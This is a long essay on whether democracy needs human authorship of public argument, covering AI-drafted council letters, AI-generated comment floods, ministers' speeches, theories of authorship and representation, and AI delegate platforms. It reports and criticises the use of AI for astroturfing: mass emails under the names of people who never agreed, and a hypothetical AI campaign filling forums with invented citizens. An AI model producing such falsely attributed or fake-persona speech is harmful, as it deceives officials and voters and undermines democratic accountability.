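# Does Democratic Legitimacy Require That Public Discourse Be Authored by Humans?

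## What legitimacy means and what AI drafting puts in question

Democracies make decisions partly by argument. Citizens write to councils and newspapers, interest groups lobby regulators, and ministers defend bills before anyone votes. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, all of them have been able to generate the text of their arguments with little effort. This raises the question of whether decisions lose some of their democratic legitimacy when software words the arguments behind them. Democratic legitimacy is the moral standing of a democratic decision to bind people, including those who voted against it.

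A resident might tell a chatbot why they object to a new housing development and send the council the letter it writes. Councils now receive many such messages. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales that is "only growing".

In another case, a consultant for a company that opposes a new environmental rule sends the responsible agency thousands of AI-assisted emails, each under the name of a member of the public. The email campaign against proposed rules on gas appliances in Southern California raised similar questions. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporters, who found that plans for energy projects and green regulations had drawn high volumes of comments, often with the help of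 automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen them out.

The remaining case is a minister whose speech or bill a model drafted. Schach's investigation for the weekly Die Zeit, *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung* (2026), found that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had apparently left the writing of several speeches and guest articles largely to an AI. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Міністр цифровізації Німеччини виступав з промовою, яку майже повністю згенерував ШІ* (2026), reporters ran 30 speeches through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which classed 22 as human, one as almost wholly AI-generated and seven as containing passages that probably came from AI. One speech with a high score, from March 2026, included a warning that children should not hand over their thinking to chatbots. The ministry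 confirmed that it used AI tools but said that people check and edit every text and that the minister or his team takes the final decisions on content.

### Legitimacy and acceptance

The word "legitimate" has two senses that people often confuse. Sociologists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate when the people living under it believe it has the right to rule. Philosophers call it legitimate when it actually has that right. Those beliefs can be wrong. Voters may accept the result of a rigged election because nobody has found the fraud, and the losers of a fair election may reject the result because of a false rumour that it was stolen. From here on, "legitimacy" means the moral standing of a decision, and "acceptance" means people's belief that it has that standing.

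AI drafting may affect either acceptance or legitimacy, and an argument about acceptance does not settle the question about legitimacy. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that even after a technically free and fair referendum, the winning side's use of AI persuasion will "forever cast doubt on the legitimacy of the outcome". Such doubt is a matter of acceptance, and showing that it is justified requires a further argument that the persuasion wronged the voters or spoiled the decision. Altman offers one: campaigns can now send each voter a different, privately tailored case, so no common debate takes place.

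The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a council clerk discards every letter that looks AI-drafted (worded wholly or mostly by an AI system, whoever chose the message) because the public distrusts such letters. This may well make the public more willing to accept the council's decision. But if some of the letters came from residents with a real objection and a right to raise it, discarding them also makes the decision less legitimate.

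### Voice and vote

Public discourse is speech addressed to fellow citizens or to government about what the public should decide. It includes the resident's letter, the consultant's emails, the minister's speech and the summary that goes out with a bill. Benefit claims and complaints about missed bin collections are not public discourse, although chatbots write many of both.

Taking part in public discourse gives a person a voice, meaning a chance of being heard, while a vote gives them a counted share in the decision itself. Everyone gets one vote, and its weight does not depend on how anything is worded. Voice has no such limit, so a retired solicitor with free afternoons can write forty letters to the planning department while a neighbour on night shifts writes none. The council does not have to count the letters as if they were votes, and one sound objection may rightly outweigh a thousand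 weak ones.

In practice, though, officials do treat the number of letters as rough evidence of how much people care, and that evidence depended on letters taking effort to write. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, points out that planning objections, letters to representatives and consultation responses have long been limited by the time or expertise they require, which many people lack. AI removes much of this difficulty. A neighbour who works night shifts can now take part more easily, which is good. But officials can no longer infer much from the number of letters, and a consultant can now produce any number of them to make a view look widely held.

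### Three accounts of what discourse is for

Why voice should matter to legitimacy depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Philosophers have given three main answers, and many combine elements of more than one.

On the deliberative account, decisions are legitimate when they come from a free and equal exchange of reasons among the people bound by them. Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship*, describe this requirement as public justifiability to all citizens as free and equal members of the community. People justify decisions to one another through discourse, so its purpose is for them to give reasons and answer the reasons they receive.

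On the epistemic account, democratic decisions are legitimate at least partly because democratic procedures tend to produce good decisions. Public discourse serves to pool what people know and catch mistakes before they become law. Who worded an argument matters only so far as it affects how well discourse does this.

On the proceduralist account, decisions are legitimate because the procedure that produces them treats people as equals, whatever the quality of the result. Discourse then serves to give each person a fair opportunity to influence others and the people who decide.

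The accounts can lead to different judgments of the same letter. Suppose the resident's chatbot finds a strong legal objection, and the resident sends it without understanding it. The council has gained useful information, so there is little to object to on the epistemic account. On the deliberative account, it is doubtful that the resident has given anyone a reason. For a proceduralist, the main issue is whether the neighbours had the same opportunity.

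### Four readings of the question

"Does democratic legitimacy require that public discourse be authored by humans?" can mean at least four things, listed here from the strongest requirement to the weakest.

1. Wording: a human must word every text.
2. Adoption: a human must adopt every text, that is, read it, understand it and put it forward as their own position.
3. Answerability: every text must have an answerable human principal. The principal is the person or body whose position the text expresses, and answerability means that there is an identifiable person whom others can ask to defend, correct or withdraw it.
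4. Decision: humans must make the final decision, and the texts that lead up to it may come from anywhere.

The readings are ordered by how much AI drafting each rules out, but a text that meets a stronger requirement does not necessarily meet the weaker ones. A lobbyist who writes a template by hand and sends it in the names of people who never saw it meets the wording requirement but not the adoption requirement. An anonymous pamphleteer may believe every line of the pamphlet and still leave readers with nobody to hold accountable for it.

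On the wording reading, all three cases fail. The resident's letter fails even if the resident read it twice and meant every word, while the lobbyist's handmade template passes. That is an odd result for anyone who cares what citizens think. The reading also needs tests of authorship to separate text that AI has tidied from text that AI has written. But people who have to find their own words often have to work out their thoughts too, and requiring human wording would protect that work.

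Whether a case passes the adoption test depends on what people did with the draft. The resident passes, having read the letter and agreed with it. Each of the consultant's emails passes only if its named sender read the message and meant it. The ministry's defence is slightly too loose, because "the minister or the minister's team" could approve a text that the minister never adopted.

Someone can be answerable for a text that nobody has adopted, as an episode in the US Congress shows. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the 2026 defence bill with a summary that opened in gibberish. A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer, including the time-stamp and the words "Claude responded". Probably nobody in the office had read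 the summary through, so nobody had adopted it. But it had a principal, and reporters knew whom to ask. Luna defended the staffer and said that there was nothing illegal about the summary.

Altman also asks who can be held to account for a decisive campaign argument that a machine came up with. The Post's reporters raise a similar worry about speeches. They note that staff have ghostwritten for members of Congress for almost as long as Congress has existed, but "a speechwriter can be summoned or fired", and a chatbot cannot. One reply is that the public always held the speaker to account, not the speechwriter, and the speaker is still there. In July 2026, Left Party members of the Bundestag cited the Die Zeit findings in a formal written question to the German government, *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues, 2026).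 They could do so because the speeches had a minister's name on them. The consultant's emails are a harder case, because if the client stays hidden and the named senders know nothing, there is nobody to ask.

The decision reading is the easiest to satisfy, and all three cases satisfy it because a council, an agency and a parliament still decide. Current guidance in the US House of Representatives comes close to this reading for legislation, because staff may use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise one. Altman's article describes a fictional European referendum in 2029 that is a useful test of whether this reading is enough. An AI drafts an initiative for mass deportations, runs the signature drive and fills online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, and the requirement is met because human voters made the decision.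 Anyone who thinks something still went wrong needs a stronger reading, at least for some kinds of speech.

The answer to the title question therefore depends on how a person reads it. Someone who answers "yes" with answerability in mind may not disagree with someone who answers "no" with wording in mind.

### How common AI drafting is

The choice matters more now that AI drafting is no longer rare, though its prevalence varies widely by channel. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found that 10% of a sample of 10,000 English-language webpages showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. On US government (.gov) sites, it was about 1% in 2026.

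Better figures exist for parliaments. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-generated versions of them, then ran it on newer texts. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of written statements to the UK Parliament in the first four months of 2026, and in 9.4% of Swedish parliamentary motions in the 2025–26 session. It also flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those were almost certainly errors, so the true British figure for 2026 is probably somewhat below 15.5%. When the classifier judged each text as a whole, the shares fell to 2.1% in Britain and 6.5% in Sweden. A keyword search found no disclosures of AI use. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* estimates that about 3% of floor speeches in the US Congress are largely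 AI-written, against 26% of "extensions of remarks", which are written additions to the record, mostly congratulations and commentary.

The evidence on citizens is patchier. A staff member in one Labour MP's office told the Guardian that about half of its emails now involve AI in some way, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). This is an impression from one inbox. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is more systematic. It covers 84 surges in requests to governments across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI, including local plan consultations in the UK and a Japanese consultation on energy strategy. In almost all of them, people submitted AI-written text by hand. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surges.

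Some channels for public comment have received very little AI-generated text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* examined 144 comments in two proceedings at the US communications regulator. Pangram, an AI detector, classed 131 of them as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the comments came from companies, trade bodies and advocacy groups, so an agency that expects a mass campaign can take little reassurance from the result.

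Nearly all these measurements rely on detection software, which misclassifies individual documents even when its estimates across thousands are fairly accurate. A clerk can use it to estimate what share of the responses to a consultation AI drafted, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a particular resident's letter.

### The order of judgement

Someone with a real case to judge, or a rule to write, can take the steps in this order.

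1. Identify who authored the text: who chose the message, who worded it, and whether a person adopted it.
2. Find the principal, and check that the text represents the people whose names are on it. Submitting a message in the name of a real person who did not agree to it is false attribution, whoever wrote the words. Organised, usually paid, advocacy that poses as the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens is astroturfing.
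3. Ask what the text does to the exchange of reasons, to the quality of the decision and to people's equal standing, since the three accounts may give different answers.
4. Take the speaker's position into account. A resident, a lobbyist and a minister have different amounts of power and owe the public different things.
5. Decide what the speaker should disclose. Origin disclosure means saying that AI produced or helped to produce the text, and sponsor disclosure means saying who organised or paid for it.
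6. Test the proposed rule against existing law and against the evidence on how readers respond to labels, and change it if nobody could enforce it.

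## Identify who authored an AI-drafted text

A clerk who doubts that a resident wrote a letter usually wants to know who chose the words. But "author" can also mean the person who decided what to say, or the person who takes responsibility for saying it. Someone who writes their own letter of complaint fills all three roles. In politics, different people often fill them, and political writers were already distinguishing these roles in the seventeenth century.

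### Hobbes: the author authorises

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained political representation by comparing it to the theatre. In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he calls someone who speaks for another person an "actor", and the person who "owns" the actor's words the "author". The author need not have composed any of those words. If a king authorises an offer and an ambassador works out the wording, the king is the author.

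For Hobbes, an agreement that an actor makes with the author's permission binds the author as if the author had made it in person. If the actor goes beyond that permission, the agreement does not bind the author. If the actor only pretends to have permission, it binds the actor alone, "there being no author but himself". So a consultant who sends emails in the names of people who never agreed is, in this sense, the only author of those emails.

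Hobbes also wrote that inanimate things cannot be authors. A hospital or a bridge can have a representative, but only because its owners or governors appoint one. Authorising someone to do something means giving them a right to do it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot cannot authorise anyone to object to a planning application, because it has no right to object itself.

This is a thin notion of authorship, since a person who approves a letter without reading it owns it as fully as one who spent a weekend on it. Hobbes made an exception for children and people who have lost their reason, who become authors of what they did only once they can judge it reasonable, but he did not ask other adults to show that they had judged anything.

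### Goffman: animator, author, principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the ordinary idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said. In casual talk one person usually plays all three roles, so people rarely notice them.

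The King's Speech, which opens each session of the UK Parliament, separates these roles completely. The King reads it aloud, ministers and their officials write it, and the position in it is the government's. If a promised railway reform doesn't happen, people blame the government, not the King. Goffman's own example, simultaneous interpretation, is less clear-cut. The interpreter voices the words of a speaker who is committed to them, though a third person may have written them.

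This scheme has a gap when AI drafts the text, because Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words. A resident who tells a chatbot to object to a housing development because of the traffic has chosen the sentiment but left the words to the software. If the instruction is vaguer, the software supplies some of the sentiment too. It is therefore better to ask separately who chose the sentiments and who chose the words.

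### Ghostwriters, form letters and petitions

People divided up these jobs long before AI. Alexander Hamilton wrote most of George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796, working partly from an earlier draft by James Madison. Washington set the themes, revised the text and signed it, and Americans have quoted it as his ever since.

A campaign group chooses the message and words of a form letter, and a supporter who sends it becomes its principal. A petition has one text and many principals. Hobbes thought that when a crowd has a single representative, each member is separately an author and owns only what he or she gave permission for. On that view, if organisers change a petition's wording after collecting signatures, those signatures don't authorise the new text.

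Scholars of rhetoric have argued about whether ghostwriting is honest. In the early 1960s the American speech scholar Ernest Bormann objected that it deceives audiences, because they judge a speaker's mind and character by words that someone else wrote. The usual defence is that everybody knows leaders have speechwriters, and that a leader who delivers a speech is responsible for it.

These positions are compatible because the objection is mainly about credit and the defence is about responsibility. A politician may deserve no praise for an elegant paragraph but all the blame for a false one. Some ethicists have proposed a similar asymmetry for AI: people can be to blame for what they publish with a language model's help, but it is less clear that they earn credit for it. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, gave a speech that warned children against handing over their thinking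 to chatbots. If AI produced much of it, listeners got a false impression of his own habits, but they still knew whom to hold responsible for the advice.

### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Comparing an AI system to a ghostwriter assumes that the system is not itself a speaker. Philosophers have tested this assumption by asking whether machines can make assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting something as claiming that it is the case. If chatbots can do this, a resident's AI-drafted letter to the council might contain the chatbot's claims as well as the resident's.

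Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, considered the question before large language models existed, using the example of software that gives route directions. He proposed that a machine can be a source of speech if it generates the content itself and delivers it, if its output responds to evidence and to the situation, and if the output could in principle be insincere. As an example of insincere output, he imagines a coffee chain paying engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops.

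By these criteria, software that gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk has, to a limited extent, authored them, since perhaps no human had ever considered those sentences. A thermometer has authored nothing, and neither has a translation program, which conveys an existing message without adding inferences. This distinction is helpful for AI-drafted text. AI that corrects a resident's grammar resembles Nickel's translation program, while AI that adds a reason the resident never mentioned has contributed to the content.

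Contributing content does not make the software answerable for it. Nickel thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its assertions. Responsibility lies with a person or a company, or with nobody, and legal and institutional rules partly determine which.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set a higher bar. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may let it meet that requirement, but it still fails the second. Sanctions are required because assertion is a social practice with rules, and rules need some penalty for breaking them. For example, a resident who lies to the planning committee risks being disbelieved next time, and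 has reason to care about that.

Other philosophers think this denies chatbots too much. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives the example of an airport announcement about a delay. If the announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker? Passengers learn about the delay either way. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see good arguments on both sides and propose a category in between, "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops.

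A consultation officer can leave this disagreement unresolved because it is mostly about what happens when a chatbot talks to its user. By sending the letter, the resident makes the claims in it, as people do when they repeat something from a newspaper. Even if the chatbot had asserted them first, the council would still write back to the resident.

### Speaking through a proxy

Authorship is harder to identify when an AI system sends the text itself. Nickel argues that a machine can be a proxy, whose words count as somebody else's. He compares it to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She picks the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but questions about why they need flour go to her father. *What Might Machines Mean?* also treats artificial speakers as proxies, in its case for their human creators. For public discourse, it makes more sense to attribute the words to the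 user, since OpenAI has no view on the housing scheme.

Nickel warns that proxies can help people avoid responsibility. An airline whose ticketing system sold seats at an old price might say that the sales do not bind it because it did not intend to sell at that price. But *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has never been only a matter of what went on in someone's mind, and that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals through existing doctrines such as agency.

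Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* sets out the conditions under which a spokesperson can speak for a principal. The principal must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the practice of speaking through a spokesperson and know that this particular person has permission to do it. The spokesperson's statement then commits the principal as if the principal had said it, even if the principal is asleep at the time. If President Nixon's spokesman repeated a claim that Nixon knew to be false, it was Nixon who lied.

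An AI system that sends letters under a resident's name without disclosing its role does not meet Ludwig's conditions. The resident may have authorised it, but the council does not know that it is dealing with a proxy and takes the letter for the resident's own speech. Ludwig also notes that when spokespeople improvise, reporters tend to attribute the words to the spokesperson rather than the principal, because the principal could not have intended the exact words. The council cannot make that distinction if it does not know that the letter was automated.

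### Should anyone still look for a human author?

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, think the search for a human author rests on a mistake, because nobody has ever fully controlled a text. In their view, language and writing tools both shape what people can think of saying. Someone who gets a first draft from a chatbot, for example, thinks about prompts instead of sentences. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel therefore regard humans, language and technology as co-authors.

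Coeckelbergh and Gunkel go further, drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that texts came to have authors only in the modern era, largely because people wanted somebody to hold responsible, and that the role of author might one day disappear. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think that language models bring that moment closer, because they produce texts with no identifiable human author. They reject the charge that anything then goes, arguing that societies would still have to work out standards of truth and ethics together and develop AI in ways that respond to other people's needs.

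Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, replies that democratic institutions cannot function without two kinds of author. One is symbolic, such as "the People", in whose name officials interpret the law while remaining accountable to voters. The other is the ordinary person who reads and writes public texts, which keeps those texts open to change. Becker thinks that a person and an AI system are too unequal to be real co-authors and that relying on AI encourages people to treat its output as beyond dispute, and would limit AI to auxiliary functions. *Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT* (2024) adds that judgement comes only with practice, so citizens who delegate it may lose an ability that democracy needs.

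In *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) accepts that language models are authors of what they generate, but denies that they are full participants in a conversation, since they share no form of life with the people they address. In Monti's view, the people who develop, use and spread these systems are jointly responsible for disclosing AI authorship and for checking the claims in the texts.

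Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are largely right about how texts come into being, but the human and machine contributions are not always hard to separate. The Inframethodology post *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT* points out that a user can document every step of an exchange with ChatGPT. That should make the software's contribution easier to identify than a human partner's.

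Their conclusion about authors is weaker, because one person can still answer for a text whose production was shared. If societies invented the author to hold someone responsible, they can still name an author for planning letters and ministerial speeches, however these were written. Becker's argument is more convincing about laws and ministers than about residents. Confining AI to an auxiliary role would take away much of the help that lets a neighbour on night shifts write to the council at all. Whether that help weakens people's ability to argue is a serious empirical question.

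### Three questions about any text

Someone judging a real text can ask three questions:

- **Did a person adopt it?** They must have read it, understood it and meant it, with the sincerity that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas expects of speakers.
- **Could they explain it?** If someone asked "why do you say that?", could they answer in their own words without going back to the chatbot?
- **Can others hold them to it?** This is the test of answerability.

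Someone can adopt a claim without being able to explain it. For example, they can understand and sincerely agree that a junction will be over capacity without being able to say how anyone would measure that.

### One letter at five levels of AI involvement

Suppose a resident objects to a plan for 40 homes on Mill Lane, near a school. The table gives the typical answers as AI does more of the work.

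| Level of AI involvement | Adopted? | Could explain it? | Can others hold them to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrects the grammar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Rewrites the resident's notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Drafts from a one-line position | Yes | **No**, not all of it | Yes |
| 4. Chooses the position | Yes, if the resident is persuaded | Often not | Yes |
| 5. Sends without review | **No** | No | Yes |

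At level 1, the resident writes a page about traffic on the school run and the software fixes the spelling. At level 2, the resident types notes: cars queue back to the bridge at half past eight, there is no pavement on the north side, and a car nearly hit my son in March. The chatbot turns them into a letter. Every claim is still the resident's, although it is worth checking that the chatbot has not changed "nearly hit" to "a serious collision".

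At level 3 the resident types "object to Mill Lane homes, too much traffic" and gets back a full page that mentions junction capacity and visibility for drivers, says the scheme conflicts with a policy in the local plan, and asks for an independent transport assessment. The resident reads it, agrees and sends it. They have adopted the text, but if a councillor asks which policy the scheme breaks, they probably cannot say, and the policy may not exist. This level gets the first "no" in the table because the AI has begun to add content, which is also roughly where Nickel draws the line between conveying a message and authoring one. A retired traffic engineer would pass at this level, and so would a resident who deleted the parts they could not defend.

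*Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares people who use language models to senior authors on scientific papers, who may write little of the text themselves. The comparison holds only as far as the user, like a good senior author, can answer questions about the content.

At level 4 the resident asks what to tell the council about Mill Lane, and the chatbot suggests objecting and picks flood risk as the reason. The resident may still adopt the letter as their own, since people often get their opinions from neighbours, newspapers and party leaflets. But it is easy to mistake acquiescence for agreement. One test is whether the resident would just as happily have sent a letter supporting the scheme if the chatbot had suggested that. A reader's comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) has a good term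 for such acquiescence. It describes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's worry about AI-written papers as being that their human instigators have "nodded-through" the text.

At level 5 the resident has set up a tool that watches for planning applications and sends objection letters on its own. The tool is an AI delegate, an AI system that speaks for a person without that person approving each message. Nobody has read the letter, so nobody has adopted it. The council can still hold the resident to it, because the resident set up the tool and the letter carries the resident's name. The resident may be unable to defend the letter but can withdraw it.

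No entry in the answerability column is "no", because answerability does not depend on how much AI did. It fails when the name on a text is false or missing, and a lobbyist could publish such a text without using AI.

A clerk usually cannot tell from the text which level a letter came from. Detection software may suggest that AI worded it, but levels 2 to 5 can all produce the same kind of prose. Writing back with a question such as "Which junction do you mean?" works better. It takes a minute, and a sensible answer shows that the resident can explain the point. A lack of reply shows very little, because people are busy. A resident who cannot explain the flood risk may still have correctly warned the council about it.

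### "People have always signed things they barely read"

Supporters send form letters they have only skimmed, shoppers sign petitions to get past the canvasser, and ministers sign piles of replies that officials drafted. If public bodies accept all this, it seems unfair to become strict when a chatbot does the drafting.

The objection works against anyone who would reject an AI-drafted letter but accept a prewritten postcard when the senders approved both with little thought. Neither is much evidence that the sender adopted the text as their own. Since both show the council that someone was willing to object under their own name, a fair clerk would give them the same weight.

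Recipients of a form letter, however, can tell that the sender did not compose it, and they read 900 copies as 900 signatures under one argument. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, observe that language models take on drafting and advising without clearly signalling that anyone has delegated the communication. AI can word each of 900 letters differently, so that each appears to come from a person who thought about Mill Lane.

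Form letters also usually come from someone who understands the argument. If a wildlife charity's template makes a claim about bats, the council can ring the charity. When a chatbot adds a similar claim to one resident's letter, there may be nobody who can explain it. The resident is still answerable for the letter, but the council will have to check the claim on its own.

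## Check whom the speech represents

Suppose the council receives a letter about the 40 homes that begins "On behalf of the residents of Mill Lane". The writer may have adopted every word and be ready to defend it, but the residents may never have asked anyone to speak for them. Knowing who authored a text does not show whether it represents the people it claims to speak for. This matters more with AI, because software can now speak in the name of thousands of people who are busy with other things or don't know it is doing so.

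### What it takes to speak for others

Most discussion of representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes them, and each suggests a different test for an AI system that claims to speak for Mill Lane.

| Kind of representation | What makes someone a representative | Test for the AI system |
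|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The represented gave them the position | Did the residents appoint it? |
| Accountability | The represented can sanction them or demand an explanation | Can the residents correct it or switch it off? |
| Resemblance | They are like the people they represent | Do its answers match the spread of opinion on the street? |
| Symbolic | The represented accept them as standing for the group | Do the residents regard it as their voice? |
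| Acting in someone's interests | They advance those interests | Does it argue for what is good for the residents, and change course when they object? |

A representative can pass some of these tests and fail others. A councillor who ignores her ward still has its authorisation, and a wildlife charity may serve the residents well even though none of them appointed it. Pitkin put most weight on acting in people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes. She objected that resemblance leaves no room for accountability, which is a serious problem for any AI system said to represent the public mainly because it answers as they would.

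An authorised representative also has to choose between following the expressed wishes of the people they represent and acting on their own view of what is best. Theorists call the first kind of representative a delegate and the second a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his work. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that designers of AI representatives face the same choice. Suppose a resident tells an AI system to oppose the homes, and the developer then offers a safe crossing outside the school. A delegate in the theorists' sense would keep objecting, while a trustee might accept. An "AI delegate" could do either, despite its name, so its user needs to know which it will do.

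Michael Saward, another political theorist, thinks Pitkin took the represented too much for granted, as though their interests were obvious. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) treats representation as a claim that an audience may accept or reject. In his terms, a consultancy (the maker) might tell the council (the audience) that a panel of simulated residents (the subject) stands for what local families want (the object). The consultancy is presenting a portrayal of the actual families, whom Saward calls the referent, and somebody chose how to portray them.

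People can "read back" such a claim, in Saward's phrase, by replying that nobody asked them or that the picture is wrong. But if the council accepts the panel and the families never learn that it exists, the claim succeeds without any challenge from the people it describes. Saward set out to explain how representation works, not when it is legitimate, so a successful claim may still be illegitimate. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, similarly argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative just by treating them as one, even without their knowledge, but that this is not authorisation. Officials who trust a simulation likewise give it influence without the mandate that only the residents could give.

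In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen distinguishes two kinds of representation. One is acting for others, as a solicitor does for a client. The other is portraying them as something, as a painter does when showing a sitter as noble or tired. AI systems now do both in politics. In either case, a clerk can ask who gave the mandate, how they can withdraw it, and who would notice a mistake.

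### How an AI delegate takes part

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate policy questions for their users, is the clearest working example of AI that acts for people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT* how they built it and what happened when people used it. A user's views pass through the system in six steps.

1. The agent interviews the user and stores notes in a "memory", a plain text document that it draws on in every later discussion.
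2. The user sets a "heartbeat", which fixes how often the agent looks for open discussions. Each time, it joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, which triggers a longer interview on that topic.
3. The agent writes a short opinion on the user's behalf.
4. It ranks a pool of candidate statements that the whole group might endorse, and can add one of its own if it finds that an important position is missing.
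5. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates in pairs, and publishes the winner as the current consensus. There is no final round. When a new candidate arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates.
6. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has produced. A weekly email shows them one recent action, which another model has picked out as the likeliest to misrepresent them.

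The user gives the agent its mandate, so in Hobbes's terms the user is the author and the agent an actor, and everyone on the site knows that agents are speaking. But the mandate is so broad that an agent may take a position on policing for a resident who talked only about traffic in the interview, because the software selects which topics its notes cover.

Low and colleagues looked for signs that the opinions really came from the users. They scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on other systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, wrote opinions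 that were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings fill in what the memories leave out. The evidence is suggestive at best, since only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people can sincerely agree with each other. Still, a council that received 54 such opinions could easily mistake one model's habits for a consensus.

The consensus statements have a different weakness, because a statement that every agent can endorse tends to be vague. When Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, two AI judges rated the site's own method the most representative but gave its statements only about 2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them.

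Users can in principle withdraw the mandate easily, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been content or may never have looked, and the figures don't show which. A correction changes only what the agent does next. Opinions it has already given in similar discussions stay as they are until the user finds and edits each one, so the busier the agent, the more work it takes to fix a mistake. The site also doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent's error or has changed their mind.

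Errors may therefore go unnoticed, because only users know what they think, and they delegated to avoid having to pay attention. The philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to citizens who defer blindly to other people's conclusions applies here too, though these citizens may be deferring to something presented under their own name.

People still seem fairly willing to accept such agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans used three methods to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each participant personally joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent that had interviewed them to speak in such a discussion, and gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking personally, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. On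 fairness, speaking and sending an agent did not differ significantly. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one said it was "steamrolled". No participant debated with other humans, and when asked to imagine doing so, participants split evenly between that and using an agent.

Agents with equal mandates still had unequal influence. In 5,947 further discussions, with agents representing invented people, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions each agent received. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their clients' wishes when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or put their demands in numbers. Agents also did better when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large did worse than the rest. A resident who knows this can therefore authorise a more effective spokesperson than a neighbour who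 doesn't.

### Simulated publics

Anthis and colleagues generated the simulated people in those 5,947 discussions from typical American demographics to test the system before real people used it. They do not present these people as forecasts of what Americans would say. The simulated people also agreed unusually easily. In an earlier round of 1,000 discussions on rules for groups of AI agents, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the participants already agreed.

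A council short of money might have a model simulate several hundred residents debating the 40 homes, then report the result as local opinion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how far such simulations can be trusted. They gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys and compared the answers with those of real people. Within demographic groups, the simulated share choosing a given answer differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. For instance, every simulated citizen preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental leave payments, while only 61% of real respondents did. Where two real groups differed in their support for a policy, the simulation correctly identified the more supportive group in 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than guessing. The other five models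 tested did about as badly.

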